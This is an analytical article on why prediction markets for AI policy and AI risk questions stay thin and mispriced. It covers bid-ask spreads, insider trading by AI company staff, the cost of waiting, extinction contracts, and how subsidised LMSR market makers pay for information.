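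One-sided order flow is also a doubtful sign of informed trading. When few people trade, the orders in any stretch are likely to be on the same side by chance. Qin and Yang checked whether runs of three or more large trades in one direction predicted how markets resolved. Those trades were right 50.18% of the time, the same rate as all trades. Large trades made early in a market did a little better, at 52.3%.

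The experiment mildly supports the idea that uninformed traders leave first, and doesn't support the idea that informed traders do. It provides little direct evidence about AI. Qin and Yang put questions about language models in a science and technology group with weather, space and medicine, and that group contains 3,969 of roughly a million markets. It has too little data for their measure of one-sidedness.

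### How a small fee becomes a large cost

A fee that drives away uninformed traders also hurts informed ones, mostly by widening the spread. In the earlier example of an even-chance contract, 10% of orders come from people who know the answer. An outside expert who puts the probability at 58% can buy at 55 cents and expects to make 3 cents before fees. Kalshi's standard fee takes 1.7 cents of that, which still leaves a profit. If the fee also drives away half of the uninformed traders, the ask rises to 59.1 cents and the contract costs 60.8 cents with the fee. The expert then stops trading, because the wider spread has added 4.1 cents to the price on top of the 1.7-cent fee.

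*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) recounts that Thomas Copeland and Dan Galai's model, which came before Glosten and Milgrom's, already had a no-trade band, which keeps out informed traders whose edge is no bigger than the spread. So the traders who leave are those who disagree only modestly with the market price, and most honest research on AI policy produces modest disagreements.

For a contract with an even chance of paying out, the table gives the largest share of orders that can come from informed traders before they stop expecting a profit. It assumes that informed traders are all equally good and that market makers just break even.

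| Informed traders pick the right side | Polymarket, politics except elections (rate 0.01) | Polymarket, Tech (rate 0.05) | Kalshi, standard (rate 0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 88% | 38% | 13% |
| 55% of the time | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| 60% of the time | 98% | 88% | 83% |

Traders with a big advantage can tolerate nearly any mix of customers. At Kalshi's standard fee rate, traders with a 2-point advantage need about seven uninformed orders for each of their own, which they won't find in a thin policy market. Polymarket's current fee rate for legislation hurts them much less.

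A market with few casual traders can still have an accurate price. In the Glosten-Milgrom model, the maker moves the quotes after every order, since each buy is evidence for the event and each sell is evidence against it. If the event is going to happen, ten informed buys among 90 random orders typically move the price from 50 cents to about 88. The same ten buys among 45 random orders move it to about 97, because informed orders are a larger share of the total. This works as long as the informed traders keep buying while the ask rises. Traders who know the outcome will do so, but an analyst who believes the probability is 60% will stop once the ask passes 60 cents.

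Qin and Yang found that wider spreads went with more accurate prices in 1,019 resolved markets. They scored each market's prices by the average squared distance from the outcome (the Brier score), where lower is better and a constant 50% scores 0.25. Each extra cent in their spread measure went with a score about 0.04 lower. They suggest that niche questions attract specialists and put off casual traders, while famous questions attract crowds who push the price around. They don't conclude that trading costs themselves help. The result probably excludes science and technology questions, since it relies on the one-sidedness measure, which those questions lack.

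### How wide spreads are

The best measurements come from Polymarket. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) followed 600 markets there over four weeks in February and March 2026: the 100 busiest, and 500 drawn at random from those with at least 100 trades in that period. In markets priced between 40 and 60 cents, the median spread was 4% of the price, or about 2 cents.

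Below 10 cents, where many questions about AI disasters trade, the median spread was 18% of the price. These spreads are much wider relative to price, which matters for some purposes, but narrower in cents. Polymarket's minimum price step fits the numbers very closely as an explanation, though Dubach suspects that makers demand more for holding long shots. Polymarket normally moves prices in steps of 1 cent, switching to a tenth of a cent only near the extremes, and its 2025 documentation put the lower switching point at 4 cents. With one-cent steps, a maker's tightest possible quote might be a bid of 5 and an ask of 6, a spread of 18.18% of the 5.5-cent midpoint, which equals Dubach's median. The quartiles, 11.76% and 40%, match one-cent gaps between 8 and 9 cents and between 2 and 3.

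If that's right, much of the spread on long shots comes from the size of the price step, and more trust between makers and traders wouldn't narrow it. In the model, a 2-cent spread at 50 cents implies an informed share of 2%. At 5.5 cents, the same share would produce a spread of less than half a cent.

Even a 1-cent spread matters at these prices. If the bid is 2 cents and the ask is 3, someone who buys "yes" at 3 and sells soon after loses a third of their money, while a sceptic who buys "no" at 98 and sells at 97 loses about 1%. Because the spread costs worried traders a larger share of their money, prices that are too low will probably be corrected less than prices that are too high, though sceptics also have to wait for a very small gain.

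Dubach's panel has only 33 markets below 10 cents. Crypto and sports supply 82% of the panel, and AI questions, if it has any, are probably among the 75 markets in its "other" group. The panel also excludes the quietest markets because it requires 100 trades in four weeks. Dubach's later paper is more useful for those markets because it covers nearly every market in its archive over 171 days from February to August 2026. Each observation is one outcome of one market on one day. The median spread was 3.8 cents, a quarter of the spreads were above 26 cents, and one in twenty was 85 cents or more. These figures leave out about a fifth of all observations, which had spreads of 90 cents or more or no spread to measure. Many of those must be order books with nothing on one side.

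The spreads fall into two groups, one at the smallest possible gap or twice that, and the other above 50 cents. Markets tend to have either a working order book or hardly any orders. The AI regulation contract's 7-cent spread in April fits neither group, but that contract traded on Kalshi, and the comparison across venues is loose.

Traders mostly avoid markets with wide spreads, so the average spread they pay is smaller than the average quoted spread. Trades in Dubach's sample on twelve days between April and August had an average effective spread of about 2.3 cents before fees. That average is a poor guide to what an expert on AI law would pay, because the expert would be trading in a market that others avoid.

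In the 100 busiest markets, each with at least $4.5 million of trading, Dubach tried to separate the part of the spread that repays makers for adverse selection. The typical amount was zero, as the model predicts for a market full of people trading for fun. But the test covered only price moves in the minute after a trade, so it could miss trading on information that takes weeks to come out, such as a hint about a Senate committee. In some of the quieter markets in the panel, one to three accounts supplied most of the offers. Glosten and Milgrom assumed that makers compete until they break even. A maker with no rival can charge more than that, and an outsider couldn't tell from the quotes whether a wide spread came from adverse selection or from a lack of competition.

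### Insiders at AI companies

Some people know when an AI company will release its next model, whereas nobody knows for certain whether Congress will pass an AI law. Markets on AI companies' decisions therefore come closest in this field to the Glosten-Milgrom model's case of informed traders who are always right. On a $1 contract with even odds, each percentage point of orders that comes from such traders adds one cent to the spread a market maker needs to break even.

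There is good evidence that some staff have traded. OpenAI fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message from Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, quoted in the Wired report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades. The February 2026 report also counted 77 suspicious positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets around launches such as the video generator Sora and the model GPT-5. These positions aren't proof of insider trading, and one person can own several wallets.

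Outsiders can usually judge whether traders had inside information only by the timing of their bets. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, as Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. They may have had inside information, or they may have read the rumours well. A market maker in the AI regulation market would need more than five years to make $13,000 if it earned half of April's spread on every contract and each day's volume matched that June day's.

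On 27 May 2026, in the biggest case involving an AI company's employee, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against a Google software engineer who traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon". They allege that he made more than $1.2 million using Google's confidential information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. He bet on which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings, rather than on AI, the law firm Sidley explains in *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026), and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued him the same day. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was just gambling, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The court's decision could matter for anyone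 at an AI laboratory who is considering a bet on a launch date.

Employers have been writing rules. OpenAI forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Apple restricted trading by employees and contractors in a filing reported in November 2026 by AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). Banks have gone further than most technology companies: at least half of the largest US banks, those that regulators class as systemically important, limit their staff's personal trades on these markets, according to Haque (2026), in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*

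The exchanges punish insiders too. Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000 on MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success (Fortune, 2026). Tupikova (2026) reports that Polymarket has referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, and describes a soldier whom prosecutors accuse of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By June 2026 the exchanges were worried about their survival as well as their reputation (ABC News, 2026).

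Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi once courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets were a "signal" in the noise. This is hard to fault as a claim about prices. For readers who want a forecast, a trader who knows the release date is the most useful one, and a rule that excludes that trader makes the price less accurate. The public can also read the price for free.

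When few uninformed traders are present, informed traders profit mainly at market makers' expense. A maker who suspects that a laboratory's staff are trading can widen the spread, offer fewer contracts or leave. Casual traders then face worse prices and some leave, so the staff make up a larger share of the remaining traders. Insiders also tend to trade only once, shortly before the market closes. The price might therefore be accurate for the last two days but useless for the six months before, when someone planning around the launch could have used an accurate price.

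In the simulations in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), makers' profits tended to rise with the amount of informed trading, because informed orders made later prices easier to predict. Makers were hurt most by a small informed group in an otherwise uninformed market, and they did worst when the price was far from the true value. Both conditions fit a model-release market just before a surprise launch. Makers would probably be safer in a market where dozens of well-informed outsiders trade every day than in one where most traders are guessing and two work for the model's developer.

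Policing insider trading can narrow spreads only if market makers believe it works. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that open trading records help to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The MrBeast case partly supports him, since Kalshi noticed an editor who had traded $4,000, but the editor stood out because he was right nearly every time. An engineer who bets once on a launch date looks the same as a lucky guesser, and whoever sold the contracts has lost the money either way.

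## When a long-dated AI question repays an expert's time

Very few people have inside information about an AI law, so someone who could improve the price is more likely to be a lawyer or a reporter who follows Congress. That person would have to do some research and then leave money in the contract for months. The profit has to make up for both, and in a thin market it is small even when the price is badly wrong.

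### The condition for trading

Suppose an expert's estimate is e cents away from the midpoint between the bid and the ask. On each contract, accepting a waiting offer costs half the spread (s/2), the exchange takes a fee (f), and the expert gives up the interest (i) that the money would have earned elsewhere. If the expert can buy D contracts at the quoted price and the research costs R in total, trading pays when

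D × (e − s/2 − f − i) > R

In April 2026, the midpoint of the AI regulation contract was 22.5%, so an expert who put the chance of a law at 10% had an edge of 12.5 cents on each "no" contract. Half the spread costs 3.5 cents, Kalshi's fee costs 1.1, and 255 days of interest at 4% a year costs 2.3, which leaves about 5.7 cents. If the expert spent ten hours on the question and values an hour at $100, they would have to buy about 17,700 contracts to recover the cost, but only about 13,000 existed. Even a person who was certain that no law would pass would need about 6,400.

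The real profit would be smaller still, because the cheapest offers go first. If the price rose by a cent for every 100 contracts the expert bought, they would stop after about 570 contracts, when buying another would no longer bring an expected gain, and would expect to make about $16. If k contracts move the price by a cent, a net edge of E cents is worth k × E²/2 cents. In a busy market at 50 cents, where a $10,000 trade moves the price by a cent, k is 20,000 and a net edge of 2 cents is worth $400. The expert would therefore earn about 25 times as much in the busy market, even though its price was less wrong to begin with.

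An expert who waited for new offers would need more than three months to buy 17,700 contracts at June's pace of about 180 a day, even if the expert were on one side of every trade. A lobbyist who works on AI bills has already done the research for other reasons, so for them R is only the time it takes to open an account and read the contract's rules, which $16 barely covers.

### The no-trade band in April

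Leaving research aside, these are the costs of one contract at April's quotes, in cents.

| | Buying "no" | Buying "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 81.00 | 26.00 |
| Kalshi's standard fee | 1.08 | 1.35 |
| Interest forgone (4% a year, 255 days) | 2.26 | 0.73 |
| Total | 84.3 | 28.1 |
| The buyer gains if the chance of a law is | below 15.7% | above 28.1% |

The band is 12.4 points wide. The spread accounts for 7 points, the wait for 3.0 and the fees for 2.4.

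Posting an order is much cheaper, provided somebody accepts it. An expert who offered to sell "yes" at 25 cents would in effect bid 75 cents for "no". With interest and no fee, the cost would be 77.1 cents, so the trade would be worth making for anyone who put the chance of "yes" below 22.9%.

Other costs are harder to quantify. *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) includes counterparty risk, the chance that the venue can't pay. For a "no" buyer who thought Kalshi had a 1% chance of failing before January 2027, that risk would add roughly 0.8 cents to the cost.

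Waiting costs the "no" buyer three times as much as the "yes" buyer, because 81 cents is about three times 26. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived the general rule. Let b be what a dollar invested elsewhere grows to by the time the contract pays, which is 1.028 here. Without any spread or fee, a trader with belief q stays out of the market when

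1 − (1 − p)b < q < pb

The band is always b − 1 wide, which is 2.8 points here. At a price of 50 cents, it is centred on the price. At 3 cents, nearly all of it lies below the price, so someone who thinks the event is even slightly underpriced can buy, while a sceptic has to believe the chance is under 0.3% before betting against it.

For a question that runs two years, b is about 1.08. The lower limit of the band is then below zero at any price under 7.5 cents, so even someone certain that the event won't happen can't profit by buying "no". At four years, the threshold is 14.5 cents. The wait alone can therefore keep the price of a contract on an AI disaster too high for years.

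By the same rule, a worked example in Shabashev (2025), *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, sets its price limit too low. Shabashev argues that a bettor who is 80% confident that JD Vance will win the 2028 election should pay no more than 64 cents, because four years in US Treasuries would have earned about 16%. But the bettor forgoes interest only on the stake, not on the full $1 payout, so the limit at 4% a year is 68 cents, still well below 80.

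### How large the effect is in real prices

Page and Clemen tested their model on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets. Prices were fairly accurate when a market was close to ending. For events further off, likely outcomes were priced too low and unlikely ones too high, as the model predicts. But distant events are also harder to forecast, so interest may not explain some of the error.

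Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, separated the effect of waiting from the effect of doubt by looking at contracts whose outcome was almost certain, such as Polymarket's "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?", where "no" traded around 96 cents for months. Buyers at that price earned about 4.2%, roughly what a savings account would have paid. If nobody seriously doubts the outcome, the 4-cent discount from $1 is mostly payment for the wait.

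One study used Polymarket markets up to the end of 2025 that ran for at least two weeks and in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. For each length of time left until settlement, it took the highest prices these contracts reached, on the reasoning that they had the least doubt left in them. It then converted the shortfall from $1 into an annual rate, which averaged 3.1% with the very highest prices and 4.4% or 6.9% with slightly lower benchmarks. The 4% in the table above is therefore about what these traders seem to have demanded.

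Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the gap between the price and the eventual payout was about 1.7 cents larger for every additional 100 days left to run. Correcting for the estimated cost of waiting removed 48% to 88% of that increase, and somewhat more when Gebele and Matthes estimated the cost from one set of events and applied it to another.

These may be upper estimates. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that the price of a 95-cent contract may reflect real doubt as well as the cost of waiting. They also dropped markets whose prices later reversed sharply. Traders couldn't have known which markets would reverse, so part of the measured discount may compensate them for that risk. The correction also did little for overall accuracy, improving the Brier score by only 0.6% for contracts with more than 180 days to run. Locked-up money shifts prices in a predictable direction, but most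 of the error in long-range forecasts has other causes.

Polymarket can reduce the waiting cost in some markets with several possible outcomes. If a trader holds "no" on four of five AI companies in a market on which will have the top-ranked model, at least three of those contracts are certain to pay, so Polymarket's software can convert the four into $3 of cash and a "yes" on the fifth company. Only the money in that "yes" contract stays tied up until the market resolves. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain prices in these markets stayed closer to $1, and closer still when there were more outcomes. This conversion doesn't work for a plain yes-or-no question about an AI law.

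### Interest on open positions

The obvious remedy is for the exchange to pay interest while the trader waits. Maresca tested this in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), using simulated markets with ten traders each, all run by the language model GPT-5.2. Each trader had $10,000 and a private sample of evidence about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and could put the rest of their money into a safe asset or a risky one. The wait was four days or two years, with or without interest, and Maresca ran 100 markets for each of the four combinations.

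| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Average error of the final price, in points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Final bid-ask spread, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Interest brought back most of the money and most of the lost accuracy, but it barely narrowed the spread. There was little accuracy to recover, because the two-year wait had added only 0.7 points of error, whereas the theory Maresca was testing had predicted about 6.

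That result probably makes thin markets look better than they are. All ten traders were already taking part, had evidence and paid no fee. Maresca had also removed a type of cautious trader that rarely took part in pilot runs. On a real AI policy question, most of the problem may be that people never trade at all, and a simulation that starts with ten willing traders can't show whether paying interest would attract them.

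Both big exchanges now pay a return on traders' holdings. Kalshi began in October 2024, paying 4.05% on both cash and open positions. By early December 2026 the rate was 3.50%, paid to US customers whose balance averages at least $250 over the month. Kalshi values positions at the last traded price, which may be days old in a quiet market, but a 5-cent error in that price changes the interest over 255 days by only about a tenth of a cent per contract.

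If the expert could earn 4% elsewhere and Kalshi pays 3.50%, waiting costs half a percentage point a year, and the no-trade band for the AI regulation contract narrows from 12.4 points to 9.8 (17.6% to 27.4%). An expert who already keeps spare cash at Kalshi gives up no interest by waiting, because the cash would have earned the same rate, so the band is 9.4 points, all from the spread and the fee. But a newcomer who deposits $81 to buy 100 "no" contracts falls below the minimum balance and earns no interest.

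Many people also give up less than 4% by tying up their cash. According to Interactive Brokers' *Interest Rates*, a customer there earned nothing on $5,000 of idle cash in a $20,000 account in November 2026, and Schwab and several large banks paid between 0.01% and 0.05%. Those customers would earn more interest at Kalshi. Someone who would otherwise buy stocks gives up more on average, although stocks carry their own risk.

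Interest matters more the further away the resolution date is. At April's quotes, with two years to run, waiting would widen the band by almost 9 points if positions earned no interest and by about 1 point if they did.

Polymarket pays 4% interest, but only on markets it selects. The 13 events eligible in March 2026 were about elections, national leaders and the war in Ukraine, not AI. The programme could make things slightly worse for the questions it omits. A trader who holds equal numbers of "yes" and "no" in a listed market collects 4% without any risk on the outcome, so they may want a better return before putting money anywhere else on the site. Gebele and Matthes raise this possibility but don't yet see it clearly in the data. They also found that Kalshi's prices for near-certain outcomes stay closer to $1 than Polymarket's. This fits the idea that interest helps, but the two exchanges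 differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle it.

Long waits have hurt other venues too. Long Bets, run by the Long Now Foundation, takes real-money wagers on distant social and technological questions. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* compared its open bets with the return on a stock index fund and concluded that Long Bets was dysfunctional as a prediction market.

### When the winnings are worthless

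Interest can't fix contracts on the worst outcomes, because the arithmetic so far assumes that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be alive to collect on a winning "yes" contract.

Let v be the value of a dollar after the event, compared with a dollar if the event doesn't happen. A buyer of "yes" gives up p dollars, which would have been worth p × (qv + 1 − q) on average, and gets something worth v with probability q. Ignoring interest and fees, the price at which a trader with belief q is indifferent is

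p = qv / (qv + 1 − q)

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. If money would keep half its value afterwards, the trader will pay up to 5.3 cents for "yes". If it would keep a tenth, they will pay up to 1.1 cents. If it would be worthless, they will pay nothing and should sell at any price above zero, because they would lose the bet only if money had become useless. A trader who puts the chance at 50% should then make the same trades as one who puts it at one in a million, so the price carries no information about which of them is right.

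The price of an extinction contract needn't fall to zero, because buying "no" still ties up money. A contract on the return of Jesus traded at about 4 cents, even though a believer who bought "yes" had little reason to expect to use the winnings. An extinction contract at that price could lead to headlines about a 4% chance of extinction, when the price might reflect only a year's interest and a few people buying for fun.

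Most AI risk questions are milder. If an AI system caused an accident that killed a hundred people, a dollar would buy as much the next day as it did before, so the price could be read as a probability as usual. In an economic crisis, the price can instead overstate the probability. Kalshi's contract on the Citrini scenario would pay out when many people had lost their jobs and needed the cash. If a dollar were worth 50% more to traders in that event, a 10% belief would support a price of about 14 cents.

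### Betting on earlier signs

The usual reply is to trade on something that would happen before a catastrophe, such as a serious AI incident or a law requiring safety tests. Such a contract pays out while money is still useful, and its earlier payout also reduces the cost of waiting.

A contract on an earlier event helps with part of the problem. Suppose a contract on a major AI incident within two years trades at 30%. A reader who thinks such an incident would lead to catastrophe 1% of the time gets a risk of 0.3% by that route, and one who thinks 20% gets 6%. Most of the argument about AI risk is over how likely an incident is to lead to catastrophe, and nobody has traded on that. An incident could even make a later catastrophe less likely, if it frightened governments into imposing protective rules. The contract's price also leaves out the risk of a catastrophe that comes without warning.

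Conditional questions, about what will happen if some other event occurs, are meant to supply the missing number. Schwarz, who used to work at the forecasting site Metaculus, writes in Asterisk that Metaculus has explored them, but that forecast users haven't adopted them and forecasters face serious technical barriers. A conditional question about extinction would also bring back the problem of worthless winnings.

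Two people who trust each other can get around that problem with a loan. The sceptic pays the worried person now, and the worried person pays back more at an agreed date if the world is still there. The worried person can spend the money while it is worth something, but must be able to repay the debt, perhaps decades later. Exchanges like Kalshi and Polymarket can't offer this, because they require both sides to put up their money in advance and leave it there until the question resolves.

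### Forecasts that cost almost nothing

AI could lower the research cost, R. If a program can produce a good estimate for $5 of computing, the expert's $16 profit in the thin book is worth pursuing, and a firm could run the same program on a thousand markets. At 5.7 cents a contract, the firm would need about 90 contracts to cover the $5, half the number that traded in the AI regulation market on that June day.

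AI forecasters may already be good enough. Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, put some into a play-money market in January 2024. He writes that they did better than most human traders there, although they ran on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, which are far weaker than current models. But Schwarz sells AI forecasts, and beating the average play-money trader is much easier than beating the best forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, which is now, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

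Cheap research doesn't reduce the other costs. A program that puts the chance of an AI law at 18% can't profit from April's quotes, and neither can a lawyer with the same estimate. Maresca's traders were AI models that received their evidence for free, but without interest they still kept five-sixths of their wealth out of the two-year markets. If many programs read the same news and reach similar estimates, they will have little reason to trade with one another.

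Polymarket's public records don't show whether a person or a program runs an account, so outsiders have to infer how much of the trading is automated. Gebele and Matthes list ten accounts that specialise in buying winning contracts for 99.9 cents after the outcome is known and waiting for the payout, which requires no forecasting. Together they made about $104,000 from some 157,000 trades, or about 66 cents a trade. The most active account made 34,994 trades with a median profit of 4 cents, which nobody does by hand.

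Thin AI policy markets showed little sign of such traders in the first half of 2026. A program with a sound estimate could have posted a bid and an ask inside the 7-cent gap on the AI regulation contract, paid no fee on most such orders and waited for someone to fill them. But the gap was still open in April, and in June hardly anyone was trading.

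## How a subsidised automated market maker pays for information

In a thin order book, an expert who spots a badly wrong price on AI regulation can expect to earn about $16, which doesn't pay for ten hours of research. A sponsor who wants the forecast can increase that profit by running an automated market maker that loses money on average. The economist Robin Hanson designed the standard one, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). It always quotes a price and trades with anyone, and the sponsor knows the largest possible loss before the market opens.

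### From a scoring rule to a market

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a question on which one person has information and everyone else knows that they have none. In an ordinary market nobody will trade with that person, so the information never affects the price.

A sponsor can avoid this by paying the person directly. A scoring rule is a formula for the payment, based on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of r receives

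a + b × ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm, a is a fixed sum and b sets the stakes. (This b has nothing to do with the b in Page and Clemen's formula.) Honesty pays best. Someone who believes 28% and reports r expects 0.28 × b × ln(r) + 0.72 × b × ln(1 − r), plus the fixed sum, and that is highest when r is 28%. Weather and economic forecasters have long used scoring rules, Hanson notes, but the rules work badly with a crowd. Ten people give ten different answers, the sponsor pays for all of them, and nobody has found a good way to merge the answers into one.

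Hanson's solution is to have forecasters take turns using a single scoring rule. Anyone can replace the current forecast by agreeing to collect the payment for the new forecast and cover the payment for the old one. Someone who raises the chance of an AI law from 20% to 28% gains b × ln(28/20) if a law passes and loses b × ln(80/72) if it doesn't. Each forecaster pays off the one before, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening forecast and the last one. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the sponsor's cost doesn't depend on how many people take part or how often they revise the forecast.

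### Prices and the largest loss

Changing the forecast amounts to buying contracts from a program that raises its price with every sale. Chen and Pennock describe such programs with a cost function, which gives the total that traders have spent. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the numbers of contracts that traders hold on each outcome, the LMSR's cost function is

C = b × ln(exp(Q₁/b) + exp(Q₂/b) + …)

A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of a contract on outcome i at any moment is

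pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/b) / (exp(Q₁/b) + exp(Q₂/b) + …)

Prices therefore always add up to $1, and a very small trade faces no spread.

Suppose b is $1,000 and a "yes" contract on an AI law costs 20 cents. Buying 442 contracts takes the price to 28 cents and costs $105, or just under 24 cents each. If a law passes, the contracts pay $442 and the trader makes $336. If not, the trader loses the $105. The scoring rule gives the same two amounts.

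The sponsor's loss is limited because no price can go above $1. If all n possible outcomes start at the same price, the most the sponsor can lose is b × ln(n), which is $693 for a yes-or-no question with b at $1,000. If the opening prices differ, the limit is b × ln(1/p), where p is the opening price of the outcome that happens. With the same b, if a market on whether a law will pass opens at 20%, the sponsor can lose up to $1,609 if it passes and up to $223 if it doesn't.

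### What a correction earns

A trader who moves the price from p to q, and is right that the chance is q, expects to earn

b × [q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The part in brackets is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a move from 20% to 28%, it is 0.28 × 0.336 − 0.72 × 0.105, or about 0.0184. With b at $1,000, the trader expects to earn about $18.

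*Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (Dudík, Frongillo and Vaughan, 2014) treats this expected profit as the value the sponsor places on the information. A sponsor who sets b at $1,000 in effect offers $18 for the news that the chance of an AI law is 28% rather than 20%. If the research takes ten hours at $100 an hour, the offer is far too low. To cover that $1,000, the sponsor would have to set b at about $54,500 and could lose nearly $88,000.

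For small corrections, the payment for correcting a price grows roughly with the square of the correction's size. Halving a small correction therefore cuts the payment to about a quarter, though the research may take just as long.

| Correction | Expected payment | b needed to pay $1,000 | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 0.105b | $9,600 | $15,400 |
| 20% to 28% | 0.0184b | $54,500 | $87,700 |
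| 20% to 24% | 0.0048b | $209,000 | $337,000 |
| 3% to 1% | 0.0092b | $108,000 | $380,000 |

The last row could represent a question about an AI disaster. The sponsor would lose $380,000 only if the disaster happened and traders had predicted it, and otherwise no more than about $3,300. But the sponsor would still have to set aside the full $380,000.

### Choosing b

At 4% a year, the $87,700 the sponsor sets aside would earn about $2,450 over the 255 days that April's contract had left to run. Unless the venue pays interest on the money, the sponsor gives up that amount, which is more than twice what the expert expects to earn.

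Hanson advises sponsors to open the market at their own best guess. If a sponsor who thinks the chance is 20% opens at 50%, with b at $54,500, the first trader can expect to make about $10,500 for telling the sponsor what the sponsor already believed.

With a large b, traders also need more money to move the price. To take it from 20% to 28%, the expert has to buy about 24,100 contracts for $5,740, and by their own estimate has a 72% chance of losing that stake. Hanson's formulas assume that traders care only about the average result. A more cautious expert with $20,000, who sizes bets to maximise the long-run growth of their money, would stop at about 22.1%, a quarter of the way. With b at $1,000, the same expert would go to 27.6%, for an expected profit of about $18. If a sponsor is relying on one cautious expert, raising b to pay them more therefore leaves the price further from their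 estimate. More traders would help, but a thin market has few by definition.

If b is too small, however, the price moves too much. Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010), in *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, show that an LMSR price never settles while traders continue to disagree. With b at $1,000 and opinion centred on 20%, one order for 100 contracts moves the price from 20% to 21.6% or 18.4%, depending on the side, so a reader who checks just afterwards sees a price about 1.6 points from the centre of opinion. Brahma and colleagues report that people in the field call the choice of b a "black art". That choice sets the sponsor's largest loss, the market's depth and how quickly the price reacts.

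Changing the market maker's formula doesn't remove the trade-off between depth and maximum loss. Chen and Pennock prove that, for a given maximum loss, no market maker in the class they study is deeper than another at every price. One may be deeper near 50% and another near the extremes.

At these sums, a sponsor who knows who the expert is would probably do better to hire them for $1,000. Hanson's case for the LMSR depends on the sponsor not knowing. Traders choose the questions they think they understand, and those who are wrong about that lose money, whereas a consultant is paid even if they misjudge what they know.

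The LMSR also gives a sponsor more information for the same subsidy when several questions are related. Hanson proves that once a sponsor has paid for logarithmic markets on a set of basic questions, prices on all their combinations cost nothing extra. Someone funding a question on a serious AI incident and another on an AI law could therefore also get an estimate of the chance of a law if there is an incident, without adding to the subsidy. A bet on that conditional question wouldn't change the price of the incident itself, and with three or more possible outcomes only the logarithmic rule has this property. Computing the prices gets hard with many questions, but two yes-or-no questions have only four combinations.

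### Paying for news that was coming anyway

Suppose the expert moves the price to 28%, and that is the correct probability. The market then stays open until everyone knows whether a law has passed, and traders take the price from 28% to 0% or 100%. With b at $54,500, the sponsor can expect to pay out about $33,300 in all, of which $1,000, or 3%, goes to the expert.

Some of the traders who collect the other 97% may have done their own research. But much of the price movement in a question like this follows publicly reported votes and announcements, or just the passage of time. If no law passes, traders collect about $17,900 in total for moving the price down from 28% as the year runs out.

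*When should prediction markets be subsidized?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by a user called llllvvuu, centres on this problem. It argues that information is a public good, which everybody can use whether or not they paid for it, so when there are few gamblers to reward informed traders, public or charitable money has to reward them instead. A maker who bids 40 cents and asks 60 for 100 contracts is in effect offering up to $40 for an opinion. That may be a fair price if the opinion would otherwise never be heard, but a poor one if it would have come out a day or even a second later.

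The proposed remedy is an auction that begins with a small offer and raises it until somebody trades, so that the sponsor pays no more than necessary. llllvvuu admits that the sponsor still overpays when the information is about to become much easier to get. For example, learning the result of a committee vote takes good contacts the day before it is published, but only a web search once it is out. The post therefore advises sponsors not to keep markets open while information is spreading freely.

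A sponsor who needs a forecast on a single question by the end of June can easily stop trading then and settle the contracts in January. If the price closes at 28%, the expected cost is $1,000 instead of $33,300. Traders have to hold their contracts until January, and nobody gets an updated forecast in the autumn, but a sponsor who is deciding in June may not mind.

Closing works less well when one market covers many linked questions, because a single result would close all of them. Dudík and colleagues instead have the market maker switch to a new cost function just before a scheduled announcement. The switch keeps the information already in the prices. In many cases it also removes the profit from knowing only the announced result, without changing the rewards for other information or the sponsor's largest possible loss. If the market covers both a committee vote and a law, someone who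 only saw the vote earns nothing, but someone with a better idea of what the vote means for the law still does. A second version lowers the reward gradually, for facts that become less useful as their date approaches. Both versions need a timetable, which exists for some votes in Congress but not for AI accidents.

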